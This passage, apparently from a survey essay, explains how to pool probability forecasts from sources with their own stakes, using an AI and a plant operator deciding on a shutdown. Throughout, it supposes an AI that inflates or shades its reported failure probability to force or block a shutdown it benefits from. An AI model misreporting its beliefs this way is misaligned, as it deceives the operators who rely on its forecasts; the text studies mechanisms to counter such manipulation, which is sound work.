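AI systems also differ in how well they can work out a strategy. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) tested eight language models in a game where an adviser with a known bias reports to someone who then decides. When told how coarse the equilibrium messages should be, the models built for step-by-step reasoning could work out the exact messages, and the others never did. Without that guidance, the models openly added their bias to the true value, and a receiver who knew the bias could subtract it. This is harmless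 when the receiver is free to interpret the report, but a pooler committed to a fixed average can't make that correction. An AI that reported 0.70 and explained that it had added 0.30 would therefore still shut down the plant.

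## First response: choose a pooling rule that a false report cannot exploit

The AI and the operator exaggerate because the pooler averages their reports. The pooler could instead commit to a rule under which exaggeration gains nothing, and would then not need to pay anyone for honesty. This is most useful where payment is hard to arrange, since a scoring rule can pay out only once somebody knows whether the event happened. Laraki and Varloot (2021), in *Level-Strategypoof Belief Aggregation and Application to Majority Judgment under Uncertainty*, look for honest pooling without payments because some events are too distant to settle and some wrong decisions could be catastrophic, as with a volcanic eruption or irreversible warming. They also mention the advisory committees of the US Food and Drug Administration, which follows the committees' recommendations about 70% of the time. There have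 been several controversies over members' conflicts of interest.

### Medians and phantom reports

The rules that work for a single yes-or-no event rely on Renault and Trannoy's assumption that each source has one preferred result, the peak, and likes other results less the further they are from it. Such preferences are called *single-peaked*. An operator who trusts their own figure and wants the plant to act on it has single-peaked preferences, with the peak at their credence. A source's preferences can be single-peaked even if they mind an overestimate much more than an underestimate.

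In 1980 the economist Hervé Moulin worked out every rule that is strategy-proof for sources like these and treats them all alike. Each one is a median of the $n$ real reports and $n+1$ fixed numbers:

$$P = \text{median}(r_1,\dots,r_n,\alpha_0,\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_n).$$

The fixed numbers are the phantom reports. If the pooler also wants the pool to equal the sources' report whenever they all agree, the lowest phantom has to be 0 and the highest 1. These two cancel each other out in the median, leaving $n-1$ phantoms that can affect the pool. With two sources, an AI and an operator, one such phantom remains. If the pooler sets it at 0.5, the pool is the median of 0.10, 0.40 and 0.5, which is 0.40, and the plant shuts down. If the pooler sets it at 0.2, the pool is 0.20 and the plant keeps running.

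With the phantom at 0.5, the operator, at 0.10, wants a pool lower than 0.40 but has no report that would produce one. Any report from 0 to 0.40 leaves the AI's report in the middle, so the pool stays at 0.40, because the median depends on how many numbers lie below it and not on how far below they lie. A report between 0.40 and 0.50 becomes the median and raises the pool, and a report above 0.50 raises it to 0.50. The AI has no reason to misreport, because the pool is already at the 0.40 it wants.

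The same argument works for any number of sources. Suppose all the other numbers are fixed, phantoms included, and the middle two are $L$ and $H$. If the remaining source reports a number between $L$ and $H$, that number is the pool. A lower report makes the pool $L$, and a higher one makes it $H$. The source can therefore get any result from $L$ to $H$ by reporting it, and reporting its true peak gets the available result closest to that peak. A linear pool also gives each source a range of possible results, but the source has to report a false number, such as the AI's 0.70, to get the one it wants.

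Brandt, Greger and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Budget Aggregation with Star-Shaped Preferences*, show why no other rules work, at least among continuous rules, where a small change in a report never makes the pool jump. With the other reports fixed, the pools one source can produce form an unbroken interval. The rule has to give the source the point in that interval nearest its peak, since otherwise the source would report whatever number produced that point. The pool is therefore the median of the source's report and the two ends of the interval, and applying this to every source gives Moulin's formula. They also prove that no further rules work even if the pooler knows more about the sources' preferences, for example that they all want to minimise squared error.

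Honest reporting is then a source's best strategy whatever the others report, so the source doesn't need to predict their reports. The AI that understated its report because it wrongly expected a high one from the operator would have no reason to do so under this rule. Even a source that reports last, after seeing every other report, gains nothing by misreporting.

A false report can sometimes exploit the ordinary median. With two sources, the median is the midpoint of their reports, which is the same as an equally weighted linear pool and creates the same incentives to exaggerate. Adding a phantom report, whose value is fixed in advance, makes the median the middle of three values instead.

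### Where to put the phantom

A phantom that the pooler places works like the one that averaging creates at one half. The pool is the credence nearer to the phantom, or the phantom itself when the credences are on opposite sides of it. With the phantom at 0.20 and the other source's credence below it, the AI could discover a crack in the valve and raise its report from 0.40 to 0.90, and the pool would stay at 0.20, which neither source reported.

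In the proof in Brandt and colleagues' paper, the phantom $\alpha_k$ is the pool when $k$ sources report 1 and all the others report 0. So to choose the phantom at the plant, the pooler has to decide what the pooled probability should be when one source is certain the valve will fail and the other is certain it won't.

The phantom affects the shutdown decision only through which side of the threshold it is on. The pool reaches 0.30 when at least two of the three numbers (the two reports and the phantom) do. If the phantom is at 0.30 or above, either source can shut the plant down alone. If it is below 0.30, both sources have to report at least 0.30. With $n$ sources and $k$ of the $n-1$ phantoms at or above the threshold, a shutdown takes $n-k$ sources. Placing the phantoms therefore amounts to setting a quota for a vote, and the pooler should probably think of it that way, because the quota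 determines who bears the burden of proof.

One natural choice is to space the phantoms evenly at $1/n, 2/n, \dots, (n-1)/n$. Brandt and colleagues prove that this is the only continuous strategy-proof rule that is *proportional*, meaning that when every source reports 0 or 1, the pool is the share of sources that reported 1. When sources report honestly, the rule gives the same number that averaging reaches in equilibrium after everyone has exaggerated. Under this rule, the pool is at least 0.30 exactly when at least 30% of the sources report 0.30 or more.

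Evenly spaced phantoms work badly for rare events. With ten sources, the lowest phantom is 0.10. If one source puts the chance of a serious accident at 0.10 and the other nine put it at essentially 0, the pool is 0.10, which is what that source could get under an average by exaggerating its report to 1. The pooler could instead put all nine phantoms at the historical accident rate, say 0.01, and the pool would be 0.01. But then the pool would rise above 0.01 only if all ten sources reported more than that.

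A pooler who trusts one source more than another can use a more general formula of Moulin's, which drops the requirement to treat sources alike. Each group of sources $S$ gets a ceiling $\beta_S$, and larger groups never have lower ceilings than the smaller groups inside them. The pool is

$$P = \max_{S}\,\min\Bigl(\beta_S,\ \min_{i\in S} r_i\Bigr),$$

so a group can raise the pool as far as its lowest report, up to its ceiling. Suppose the AI alone has a ceiling of 0.50, the operator alone has 0.25, and the two together have 1. With the AI at 0.40 and the operator at 0.10, the pool is 0.40. If they swap credences, the operator can raise the pool only to 0.25, and the plant keeps running.

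### Ordered outcomes such as eruption size

Often there are more than two possible outcomes. Taking the median separately for each one runs into trouble, because the results may not add up to 1. Suppose three volcanologists give these probabilities for the size of an eruption:

| | Small | Moderate | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volcanologist A | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Volcanologist B | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
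| Volcanologist C | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Linear pool | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Middlemost cumulative | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Proportional cumulative | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.33 |

The medians of the three columns are 0.40, 0.30 and 0.20, which add up to only 0.90.

Because the sizes have an order, Laraki and Varloot can avoid this by pooling cumulative probabilities, the chance that the eruption is *at most* a given size. The three volcanologists' cumulative probabilities are 0.70, 0.40 and 0.10 for "small" and 0.90, 0.80 and 0.40 for "at most moderate". The *middlemost cumulative* rule takes the plain median at each level, which gives 0.40 and 0.80, and subtracting adjacent medians gives the probability of each size. No size can get a negative probability, because each volcanologist's cumulative probabilities never fall as size increases, so their medians don't either. The *proportional cumulative*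 rule adds evenly spaced phantoms at each level, here one third and two thirds, before taking the median, which gives 0.40 and 0.67.

Both rules are *level-strategyproof*: for any threshold size, no source can misreport to bring the pooled probability of an eruption at or below that size closer to the source's own. This holds even if nobody knows in advance which threshold will matter. If C reports that a large eruption is certain, the linear pool's probability of a large eruption rises from 0.30 to 0.43, but the results of both cumulative rules do not change.

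The two rules have different weaknesses. The middlemost rule returned B's probabilities unchanged and ignored how far A's and C's were from them. In Laraki and Varloot's example, two experts are certain of one outcome and a third is certain of another. The middlemost rule gives the first outcome probability one, whereas the proportional rule gives it two thirds and the second outcome one third. Laraki and Varloot prove that the proportional rule is the only level-strategyproof rule that splits the probability this way when every expert is certain.

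But the proportional rule can give zero probability to an outcome that every source thinks possible. If one expert reports 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20 for the three sizes and another reports 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60, the single phantom at one half is the median at both levels. The pool is then 0.50, 0 and 0.50, which gives a moderate eruption no chance. Laraki and Varloot don't think this matters if the decision depends only on whether the eruption passes some threshold. It would matter a great deal to a town that has to prepare differently for a moderate eruption than for a large one.

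### The impossibility theorem

Level-strategyproofness protects only one kind of question, and Dietrich and List (2023), in *The impossibility of non-manipulable probability aggregation*, prove that no reasonable rule protects them all. They call a rule non-manipulable if no source can ever move the pooled probability of any proposition towards its own by misreporting. They add two mild conditions. If all the sources report the same probabilities, those become the pooled ones, and no single source always determines the result. No rule meets all three conditions unless the sources are judging only one proposition and its negation.

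The proof shows that a non-manipulable rule would have to be an average, which is manipulable:

1. Suppose a source changes its probabilities for other propositions but keeps its probability for the valve failing. If the pooled probability of failure moved, it would move either towards the source's credence or away from it. In one case the source could gain by making the change, and in the other by reversing it. So the pooled probability of each proposition can depend only on the reports about that proposition.
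2. Given the condition about agreement, it follows that a proposition to which every source gives probability 0 must get 0 in the pool. A classic result from 1980 and 1981, by Aczél and Wagner and by McConway, is that only weighted averages have both of these properties.
3. Any average rewards exaggeration unless one source has all the weight.

Weakening the agreement condition doesn't help much, because the theorem still holds if the pooler has to respect a consensus only when every source is certain about everything.

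As long as the only question is whether the valve fails, the result that forces an average in step 2 doesn't apply, because there is only a single proposition and its negation. Moulin's medians therefore remain available. The result does apply once the plant also asks about a pump, or distinguishes between a valve that sticks open and one that sticks shut.

Dietrich and List describe a partial solution for questions that divide into separate parts. If the pooler treats the valve and the pump as independent, it can take the median for each and multiply them to get the chance that both fail. No source can then manipulate the valve or pump figure in its own favour, but it can still manipulate the joint figure, which is the one that matters if the decision depends on both failing. Suppose the AI, the operator and an outside expert put the valve's chance of failure at 0.40, 0.10 and 0.20, and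 the pump's at 0.10, 0.30 and 0.50. The medians are 0.20 and 0.30, so the pooled chance of both failing is 0.06. The AI believes it is 0.04, and can bring the pooled figure down to that by reporting about 0.13 for the valve, even though it thinks the valve is *more* likely to fail than the median of 0.20.

The theorem doesn't contradict Laraki and Varloot's result, because their rules protect only threshold events such as "at most moderate". In the volcano case, B gives a moderate eruption 0.40 and the proportional rule gives it 0.27. If B lowers its report for a small eruption from 0.40 to 0.30 and raises its report for a moderate one to 0.50, the pool becomes one third for each size. The pooled probability of a moderate eruption is then closer to B's credence, but that of a small one, which had matched B's credence exactly, is further away. Laraki and Varloot prove a similar impossibility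 themselves. If a level-strategyproof rule also had to make each event's probability depend only on the reports about that event, one source would have to dictate the result.

### What remains unsettled with three or more outcomes

Dietrich and List's condition is strict because it counts any movement on any proposition as manipulation, even if the source ends up worse off overall. A weaker condition requires only that no source can bring the pooled probabilities as a whole closer to its own by misreporting. Whether a rule can meet it depends on how sources measure closeness. Most of the results use the sum of the absolute differences across outcomes.

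For that measure, Freeman and colleagues introduced a family of strategy-proof rules with *moving phantoms* in 2021, and *Discrete Budget Aggregation* (2025) defines it precisely. For each outcome, the pooler takes the median of the $n$ sources' reports and the same $n+1$ phantoms. The phantoms start at 0 and rise until the medians add up to 1. Suppose two sources both put the chance that the valve works normally at 0.80. The AI gives the other 0.20 to sticking open, and the operator gives it to sticking shut. In one version, called independent markets, the phantoms stay evenly spaced as they rise. When they reach 0, 0.30 and 0.60, the medians are 0.60 for working normally and 0.20 for each fault. These add up to 1, so the phantoms stop there.

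This result is hard to defend, because both sources reported 0.80 for normal operation and the pool gives 0.60. Both would prefer the plain average of 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10, which is half as far from each of them. Another rule in the family avoids this problem but tends to give majorities too much weight. Brandt and colleagues prove that with at least three sources and three outcomes, no rule for this measure can be strategy-proof, proportional and *efficient*, meaning that no other result would be better for some source and worse for none. They prove the same when sources care only about the largest gap on any outcome. They conjecture it for a range of measures in between, including the straight-line distance that underlies the quadratic score, so the question was still open for that score.

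They do find one kind of preference for which all three properties are compatible. A source with these preferences divides the pooled probability of each outcome by its own probability for that outcome, and judges the pool by the lowest ratio. The pooler should then choose the probabilities that maximise the product of the sources' lowest ratios. In the valve example, this gives two thirds for normal operation and one sixth for each fault.

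A pooler therefore has to guess how the sources judge closeness, and a wrong guess can leave the rule open to manipulation. Laraki and Varloot show that, with four or more outcomes, a rule that gives probability 0 to everything all the sources consider impossible can't be strategy-proof both for threshold events and for the sum of absolute gaps, unless one source dictates the result.

### A credence and a preferred result

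All these rules make it safe for a source to reveal the result it wants. The stubborn AI and operator each want the plant to act on their own credence, so for a single event the median solves the problem completely. But a source with a stake wants a result that differs from its credence. Chambers and colleagues criticise both Dietrich and List and an earlier version of Laraki and Varloot's work on these grounds. They argue that defining manipulation as moving the pool closer to one's own belief leaves out the decision and what people want from it, and that nobody can predict what a source will report without knowing those.

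Suppose the AI's credence is 0.05, but it gains from a shutdown. With the phantom at 0.5 and the operator at 0.10, an honest report gives a pooled probability of 0.10 and the plant keeps running. If the AI reports 1, the pooled probability is 0.50 and the plant shuts down. Moulin's theorem still holds, since 1 is a pooled probability the AI would be happy with. But the AI has honestly reported its preferred result, and the pooler has recorded it as the AI's credence.

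Smaller stakes are harder to spot. If the AI loses $s(P-q)^2$ when the pool $P$ differs from its credence $q$ and also gains $v$ per unit of pooled probability, it most prefers a pool of $q + v/(2s)$. With a credence of 0.40 and $v = 0.4s$, it reports 0.60. The pooler could not tell from that number that a third of it comes from the stake.

The argument for the median is that even a source with a stake can move the pool only between $L$ and $H$, bounds set by the other reports and the phantoms. The table shows how far each source can move the pool if the other source reports honestly.

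| Rule | Range open to the AI | Range open to the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool, equal weights | 0.05 to 0.55 | 0.20 to 0.70 |
| Median with phantom at 0.5 | 0.10 to 0.50 | 0.40 to 0.50 |
| Median with phantom at 0.2 | 0.10 to 0.20 | 0.20 to 0.40 |

With the phantom at 0.5, the AI can still shut the plant down on its own. With the phantom at 0.2, it can't, but an operator who wants to keep the plant running can block any shutdown by reporting 0. With only two sources, the pooler has to choose which one to guard against.

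More sources make the bound much stronger. If the pooler adds an outside expert at 0.20 and takes the plain median of the three, the AI can only move the pool between 0.10 and 0.20. In general, one dishonest source out of three can't push this median outside the range of the two honest reports, as long as nobody controls more than one source.

The bound also makes the median discard information. If three sources report 0.20, 0.30 and 0.35, the median is 0.30, and it stays 0.30 if the third finds a crack and reports 0.95 instead. The average would rise from 0.28 to 0.48. The median limits the effect of an informed alarm as much as that of a self-interested one. When Alur and colleagues pooled repeated runs of one forecasting system, the median was as accurate as the mean, but there was little private information to lose in those runs. The loss is likely to be larger when each source has seen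 something the others haven't.

Asking the sources for more information doesn't easily make up for this. Riley (2015), in *Mechanisms for Making Accurate Decisions in Biased Crowds*, studies groups that vote on a yes-or-no question, where each member wants the decision to match their own opinion. In one example, three judges decide which of two debating teams is better. Each judge recognises the better team 90% of the time if it is one team but only 40% of the time if it is the other, and majority vote is right 66% of the time. Under an alternative rule, the judges also predict how the others will vote, and a team wins if its support is higher than predicted. With honest predictions, this rule is right 75% of the time. But a judge who wants to help a team predicts that nobody else will support it, and when every judge does this, the result is the same as a majority vote.

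Riley shows that a rule that doesn't use chance can make almost no use of predictions if it must give strategic members a reason to be honest and treat all members alike and all options alike. In a numerical search over rules that do use chance, none that used predictions beat the majority vote. Rules that don't guarantee honesty can do better. Riley also tests a simple rule that combines the level of support with the median prediction. It matches the majority vote when everyone is strategic and makes 25% to 50% fewer mistakes when half the members are honest.

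## Second response: pay for accuracy until it outweighs the stake

With medians and phantom reports, each source reports the result it wants, which misleads the pooler whenever that differs from the source's credence. The pooler can instead use payments to offset what the source stands to gain, so that the source reports its credence. The pooler can then keep an ordinary average, along with the information a median discards. If the pooler knows a source's stake, it can deduct that stake from the source's pay. Otherwise, it can try to pay so much for accuracy that the stake has little effect.

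### Deducting a known stake

Suppose the AI gains $B$ from a shutdown and the pooler knows this. The pooler pays the AI a quadratic score on its own report and takes off $B$ whenever the plant shuts down. After a shutdown, the AI's pay and stake together come to

$$\bigl[s\,(1-(r-x)^2) - B\bigr] + B = s\,(1-(r-x)^2).$$

If the plant keeps running, there is no gain and no deduction, so the total is again just the score. Suppose $B = 0.05s$, the AI's credence is 0.40, and the operator reports 0.10. Without the deduction, the AI expects $0.76s$ from an honest report and $0.80s$ from a report of 0.50, which shuts the plant down. With the deduction, it expects only $0.75s$ from reporting 0.50.

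Boutilier calls a payment of this kind a *compensation rule* and proves that nothing else works. Let $b(d,x)$ be what the source gains from decision $d$ when the outcome is $x$. For a yes-or-no event, no report beats the honest one exactly when the payment has the form

$$G(r) + G'(r)(x-r) - b(d,x)$$

for some convex function $G$. The first two terms are Savage's general form of a proper score, and the last removes the stake. If $G$ is strictly convex, every false report does worse. The proof in one direction is the calculation above. In the other, if honesty is always best, then payment and stake together must be a proper score, so they have Savage's form, and subtracting the stake gives the formula. The pooler therefore doesn't have to reimburse the source for what honesty costs it. It only has to take away what the source would gain by lying.

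Boutilier's model has a single expert, but the deduction also works in a pool. The deduction depends only on the decision the pooler takes, so the AI doesn't need to know the operator's report, the weights or the threshold. The pooler can keep its policy secret, as long as the source can check afterwards which decision it took. An operator who loses money from a shutdown instead gets a bonus equal to that loss when the plant closes.

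A source might refuse these terms. If $B$ is above $0.75s$, an AI with a credence of 0.50 that reports honestly causes the plant to close and expects to owe money. Boutilier also considers a source that stays silent because it hopes the pooler will choose its favourite decision anyway. To rule this out, the pooler has to guarantee the source at least as much as that decision would have brought it. The cheapest rule that does so pays the AI $B$ for each week the plant runs and nothing for each week it is closed. The AI then ends up with $B$ whatever it reports, so it has no reason to lie but no reason to be honest either.

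The payments can thus be as large as the stakes. Boutilier concludes that a pooler should look for sources whose interests roughly match its own, who have little stake in the decision, or who can't refuse. He thinks employees often meet the first condition and outside consultants the second. An AI that the plant itself runs presumably meets the third.

### When the pooler knows the stake only roughly

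Deducting the wrong amount leaves part of the stake in place. Suppose the pooler knows only that $B$ lies between $0.04s$ and $0.05s$, and deducts $0.045s$. An AI whose true gain is $0.05s$ still gains $0.005s$ from a shutdown. A lie of size $d$ costs it $sd^2$, so it lies only if its credence is at least 0.43, within about 0.07 of the 0.50 it has to report. With no deduction, it would lie at any credence above 0.28. If its true gain is only $0.04s$, the deduction is too large, and an AI with a credence between 0.50 and 0.57 reports just under 0.50 to keep the plant running.

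Boutilier proves a general version of this. If the pooler knows the source's gain from every combination of decision and outcome to within $\delta$, the source can gain at most $2\delta$ by lying. The limit falls to $\delta$ if the pooler always picks the same point in each range, such as the midpoint, because its errors on different decisions then can't add up. Under the quadratic score, a limit of $\delta$ keeps the report within $\sqrt{\delta/s}$ of the credence. Because of the square root, halving the uncertainty about the stake shrinks the largest possible lie by only about 30%.

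The remaining lies do limited damage because they change the decision only when the honest pool is already near the threshold, where the pooler is almost indifferent. Suppose a shutdown costs the plant \$120,000 and an accident costs \$400,000, so the threshold is 0.30. Without a deduction, the worst case is an AI whose honest probability is 0.28 forcing a closure when the honest pool is 0.19, which wastes about \$45,000. With the rough deduction, the worst case is an AI whose honest probability is 0.43, and the waste falls to about \$14,000.

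Boutilier then observes that penalties for lying matter only near the points where the decision changes, so the pooler can concentrate them there. A simple way to do this at the plant is a bet that pays the AI $k(x - 0.50)$ if the plant shuts down, where 0.50 is the report at which the AI tips the pool. The pooler can calculate that number once both reports are in. An AI at 0.40 that forces a shutdown expects to lose $0.10k$ on the bet. With $k = s$, the AI's possible pay has the same range as under the quadratic score, but it expects to lose ten times as much by lying. An AI with $0.005s$ left to gain would lie only within 0.005 of the tipping point, compared with 0.07 under the quadratic score.

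The drawback is that the bet doesn't reward an AI for reporting its exact probability. An AI at 0.40 and one at 0.05 both do best with any report below 0.50. A pooler who also needs the exact probability for its maintenance schedule must add an ordinary score. With more than two possible decisions, Boutilier recommends the heaviest penalties at the boundaries where a wrong decision would harm the pooler most.

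He also suggests that a sufficiently convex score could make a source with a partly unknown stake completely honest if the pooler chose its decision partly at random, with odds that changed smoothly with the forecast. This looks too optimistic, because the source's stake would then also vary smoothly with the forecast, and a smooth stake always makes some small lie worthwhile.

### Why no budget buys complete honesty

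Wüthrich, York and Parkes, in *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, ask what a pooler can achieve if it doesn't know any source's stake. In their example, a city asks $n$ experts for the chance of an extreme weather event and then decides how much to spend on flood barriers. Spending increases linearly with the average probability, with slope $\ell$. Expert $i$ gains $c_i$ for every dollar the city spends, where $c_i$ is positive for an expert with ties to a construction company and negative for one whose property the barriers would devalue. The city knows neither the credences nor the stakes. The absolute values of the stakes add up to at most $\gamma$, and the city can pay the experts at most $\beta$ in total.

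The formula for a single source with a smooth stake already gives the scaling. Give each expert a quadratic score with a maximum of $\beta/n$. Raising a report by $d$ raises spending by $\ell d/n$, which is worth $c_i\ell d/n$ to the expert and costs $\beta d^2/n$ in expected score. The best lie is therefore

$$d_i = \frac{c_i\,\ell}{2\beta},$$

and it moves spending by $\ell d_i/n$. If all the stakes point the same way, adding up the effects gives a total error of

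$$\frac{\gamma\,\ell^2}{2\beta n}.$$

The slope is squared because a steeper decision makes lying more attractive and also means each lie changes the decision more. Suppose the city spends \$100 million more at a probability of 1 than at 0, pays 20 experts up to \$5 million in total for accuracy, and the experts together gain 5 cents from each dollar it spends. Each expert then overstates the risk by 0.025, and the city overspends by \$2.5 million.

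The theorem that Wüthrich and colleagues prove is that no cleverer design gets rid of the error. It covers every payment rule that would be strictly proper if nobody had a stake, including rules that shift the money towards whichever experts happen to be influential. It also covers every decision rule, however discontinuous. For some credences and stakes, the error is at least about

$$\frac{1}{16}\cdot\frac{\gamma}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\ell^2}{n\ln(3n)}$$

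when the stakes are small. For the flood city, the exact version of the bound comes to about \$60,000, roughly a fortieth of the error under the plain quadratic score. So a better design might reduce the error a good deal, but it can't reduce it to zero with any finite budget.

The proof goes roughly as follows:

1. Start with every expert's credence at 0 and raise them to 1, one expert at a time in random order. Spending changes by $\ell$ in total along the way. The budget limits how heavily the payments can punish false reports along the same path.
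2. So there is at least one step, involving one expert, where spending moves a lot relative to the penalty.
3. Cut that step into $J$ equal pieces. On average, each piece moves spending $1/J$ as far as the whole step, but the penalty for misreporting across one piece is only $1/J^2$ as large.
4. With enough pieces, the stake outweighs the penalty on at least one of them, and an expert whose credence is at one end of that piece does better by reporting the other end.

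The theorem still applies if the city chooses a less sensitive decision rule, because such a rule would miss the intended decision even if everyone were honest. The general theorem replaces $\ell^2/(n\ln(3n))$ with a measure of *sensitivity*, meaning how much the decision can move as the sources' credences change one after another. Boutilier's exact results still hold because his pooler knows the stake and can tailor the payment to it.

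A decision that jumps is the worst case. If it can jump by an amount $d$, then for some credences the error is at least $d/16$, whatever the budget and however small the stake. The plant's shutdown rule is such a jump. If the plant can run at partial output, the pooler could replace the rule with a gradual one that cuts output from full at a pooled probability of 0.20 to nothing at 0.40. With $B = 0.05s$ for a full closure, and in proportion for a partial one, the AI then reports 0.46 instead of 0.40, and the cut in output rises from 25% to 41%. Under the threshold rule, the same stake closes the plant completely. Doubling the score halves the excess cut under the gradual rule, but under the threshold rule the AI still forces a shutdown at some credences.

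### Putting the money where the decision is sensitive

Wüthrich and colleagues also design a payment that comes close to the lower bound, which they call the *adaptive-payment mechanism*. It keeps the intended decision rule and changes only the scores. For a single source with credence $q$ and decision rule $f$, the expected payment changes with the report at the rate

$$\frac{\beta}{6}\left(1+\frac{|f'(r)|}{\int_0^1|f'(x)|\,dx}\right)(q-r).$$

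This is zero only at $r=q$, so the payment is proper. The first term in the bracket spreads half of the incentive evenly over all reports, and the second puts the other half where the decision reacts most. If the gradual cut in output depended only on the AI's report, a small lie between 0.20 and 0.40 would cost three times as much as under an even payment with the same budget, and a small lie anywhere else would cost half as much.

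With several sources, the mechanism uses the steepest slope that any combination of the other reports could produce, which weakens it at the plant. When the operator's report also counts, the AI's report can affect output anywhere between 0 and 0.80, and the penalty in that range is only an eighth higher than under an even payment. For a plain average, the slope is the same everywhere, so the mechanism reduces to a quadratic score. With the constants that Wüthrich and colleagues chose, it penalizes a lie only a sixth as heavily as a quadratic score that uses the full budget.

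Its advantage is a guarantee that, for decisions that rise in a straight line between two limits, the error never exceeds a fixed multiple of the lower bound, apart from a logarithmic factor. This holds even if the sources haven't reached an equilibrium, as long as each responds sensibly to some reasonable guess about the others. The pooler can shrink the error further by counting each report only up to a distance $\alpha$ from a chosen centre, which limits how far it can pull the average. The error bound then falls in proportion to $\alpha$, but the pooler ignores some of what an alarmed source reports.

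### Stakes that somebody has to pay for

The problem is different when the experts have no stake of their own and a third party has to bribe them. Suppose a construction company earns 5 cents on every dollar the city spends and can promise experts a share. The city plans to spend \$30 million plus \$100 million times the average probability the experts report. Wüthrich and colleagues show that a large enough budget for accuracy payments makes every bribe unprofitable, so the experts report exactly what they believe. With $n$ experts, a budget of $100/n$ million dollars is enough, which is \$100 million for one expert, \$5 million for 20 and \$1 million for 100.

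For example, suppose there are 20 experts and a \$5 million budget, and the company bribes the experts a total of one cent for every dollar the city spends. Their lies raise spending by \$3 million, which earns the company \$150,000. But the company also owes that cent on at least \$30 million the city would have spent anyway, so the bribe costs more than \$300,000.

The guarantee therefore depends on the form of the bribe. If the company promised a cent only on each dollar above \$30 million, and the honest average were 0.10, the bribe would cost \$130,000 and still bring in \$150,000. Wüthrich and colleagues don't consider bribes of this kind. Their guarantee also requires a decision that never falls to zero, so it doesn't cover a plant that normally does nothing when the probability is low. Nor does it help against an AI that leans towards high numbers because of its training. That lean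 needs no new payment each time, so the pooler can't prevent it by making bribes too expensive.

### Loans in Uganda

Wüthrich and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with a simulation of village lending. They took the spread of repayment rates and the amount of disagreement between neighbours from a study they ran in 2021 with Makerere University in Uganda. They asked people in four villages how likely each of their neighbours was to repay a loan, then lent about \$80 each to 79 smallholder farmers, 85% of whom repaid in full. That study didn't use the adaptive-payment mechanism.

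The simulated lender earns 20% on a repaid loan and loses the whole amount otherwise. It bases the size of each loan, from a minimum up to the full amount, on the neighbours' average report. It sets the budget high enough to defeat a briber who would gain 10% of the loan. Lending the full amount to everyone brings a profit of 2% of that amount per loan.

| Neighbours consulted | Best profit per loan | Best return per dollar lent |
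|---|---|---|
| Lend to everyone, ask nobody | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.0186 | 0.0188 |
| 500 | 0.0375 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 0.04 | 0.0567 |

With ten neighbours, the lender does slightly worse than if it had asked nobody. It does better only if it makes the loan size respond less steeply to the reports. This is because the budget is large. The formula for the sufficient budget gives about 1.2 times the full loan when there are ten neighbours and the minimum loan is a fifth of the full amount.

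The simulation assumes honest reports, because the theorem guarantees them at that budget. It shows what the neighbours' information would be worth after paying for it, but can't show whether real neighbours would report honestly. It also treats their errors as independent and centred on the true repayment rate, so 500 neighbours together are almost never wrong. Real neighbours' errors would be correlated, because they would share rumours and blind spots.

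### Who can know the stake

To use a compensation rule, the pooler must know each source's stake, while the adaptive-payment mechanism requires only the total, and only to judge how large the remaining error might be. Boutilier defends the compensation rule's requirement by arguing that poolers nearly always know something about sources' stakes. It would be "unheard of", he writes, for a company's chief strategy officer to have no rough idea of what a division head gains from a new product. He adds that a pooler who ignores a source's interests has no reason to trust its forecast.

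That reply is persuasive for a division head but less so for an expert with undisclosed investments. Asking the source about its interests doesn't solve the problem, because a source that will misreport its forecast will also misreport its interests. Boutilier mentions preliminary work with Tuomas Sandholm which suggests that, in general, no payment can elicit both the forecast and the interests truthfully if the pooler then takes the decision that looks best.

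### What counts as payment to an AI

These results assume that the source benefits from its pay, as a person does from a wage. A training reward is a number that a training procedure uses to adjust an AI's parameters, so that outputs like the ones that earned high rewards become more likely. The system that made the report doesn't receive anything, and after training ends, a promised score has no effect unless training has left the system disposed to respond to such promises. So $s$ and $B$ have no common unit, and the pooler can't be sure that doubling $s$ will halve the lie.

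A developer can instead build the compensation rule into training by rewarding the AI with a proper score and subtracting from its other rewards whatever part rises with the pooled probability. The developer has an advantage over any employer because it wrote the rewards and can work out the stake from them. But the AI may have learned something other than what the rewards describe. For example, an AI that earned rewards for avoided accidents early in training may keep overstating risks after the developer has corrected the reward.

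The plant could also pay the company that supplies the AI. A company does gain from money, and it can retrain or replace a system that scores badly. But the plant then has to account for the company's own stake. A supplier that fears a lawsuit after a missed failure, for example, gains when the AI reports high probabilities of failure.

### More sources, less effort

On a fixed budget, adding sources reduces the error from manipulation as $1/n$, but Wüthrich and colleagues acknowledge that it also gives each source less reason to work at its forecast. In the flood example, going from 20 experts at \$5 million to 100 at \$1 million cuts the budget per expert from \$250,000 to \$10,000. An expert whose extra research would lower their expected squared error by 0.05 would earn about \$2,100 for it in the smaller group and about \$80 in the larger one. In the loan simulation with 500 neighbours,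 the budget that maximises profit is less than a dollar for an \$80 loan, or a fraction of a cent per neighbour, which is probably too little to make anyone think carefully about a neighbour's finances.

Wüthrich and colleagues reply that ten neighbours were enough to make the scheme worthwhile in their setting. Effort may also matter less for AI sources, because running one more forecasting system costs little. But the error falls as $1/n$ only if the total stake stays fixed. If every new source brings a stake of the same size $c$ in the same direction, then $\gamma = nc$ and the error is $c\ell^2/(2\beta)$ however many there are. Boutilier finds a related problem when experts revise a shared forecast in turn, because the subsidy needed to keep them all honest and willing to take part grows with their number. A hundred copies of one AI would all lean the same way, so a pooler who wants to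 benefit from adding sources needs ones whose stakes are small or point in different directions.

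## Third response: let past accuracy set each source's influence

An AI may not value money, but any source that wants to move the pooled probability needs weight in the pool. The pooler can give or remove weight without spending money, so it can tie each source's weight to the accuracy of its earlier reports. An operator who raises a false alarm every week then gradually loses the power to close the plant. The pooler doesn't need to know any source's stake, and it can calculate the weights from each source's record instead of guessing them.

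The American site FiveThirtyEight weighted polls partly by each pollster's past performance and published its pollster ratings, which could affect a pollster's future business. Roughgarden and Schrijvers (2017) use this as the motivating example in *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts* and ask whether the ratings give pollsters a reason to misreport.

### Sources that want weight

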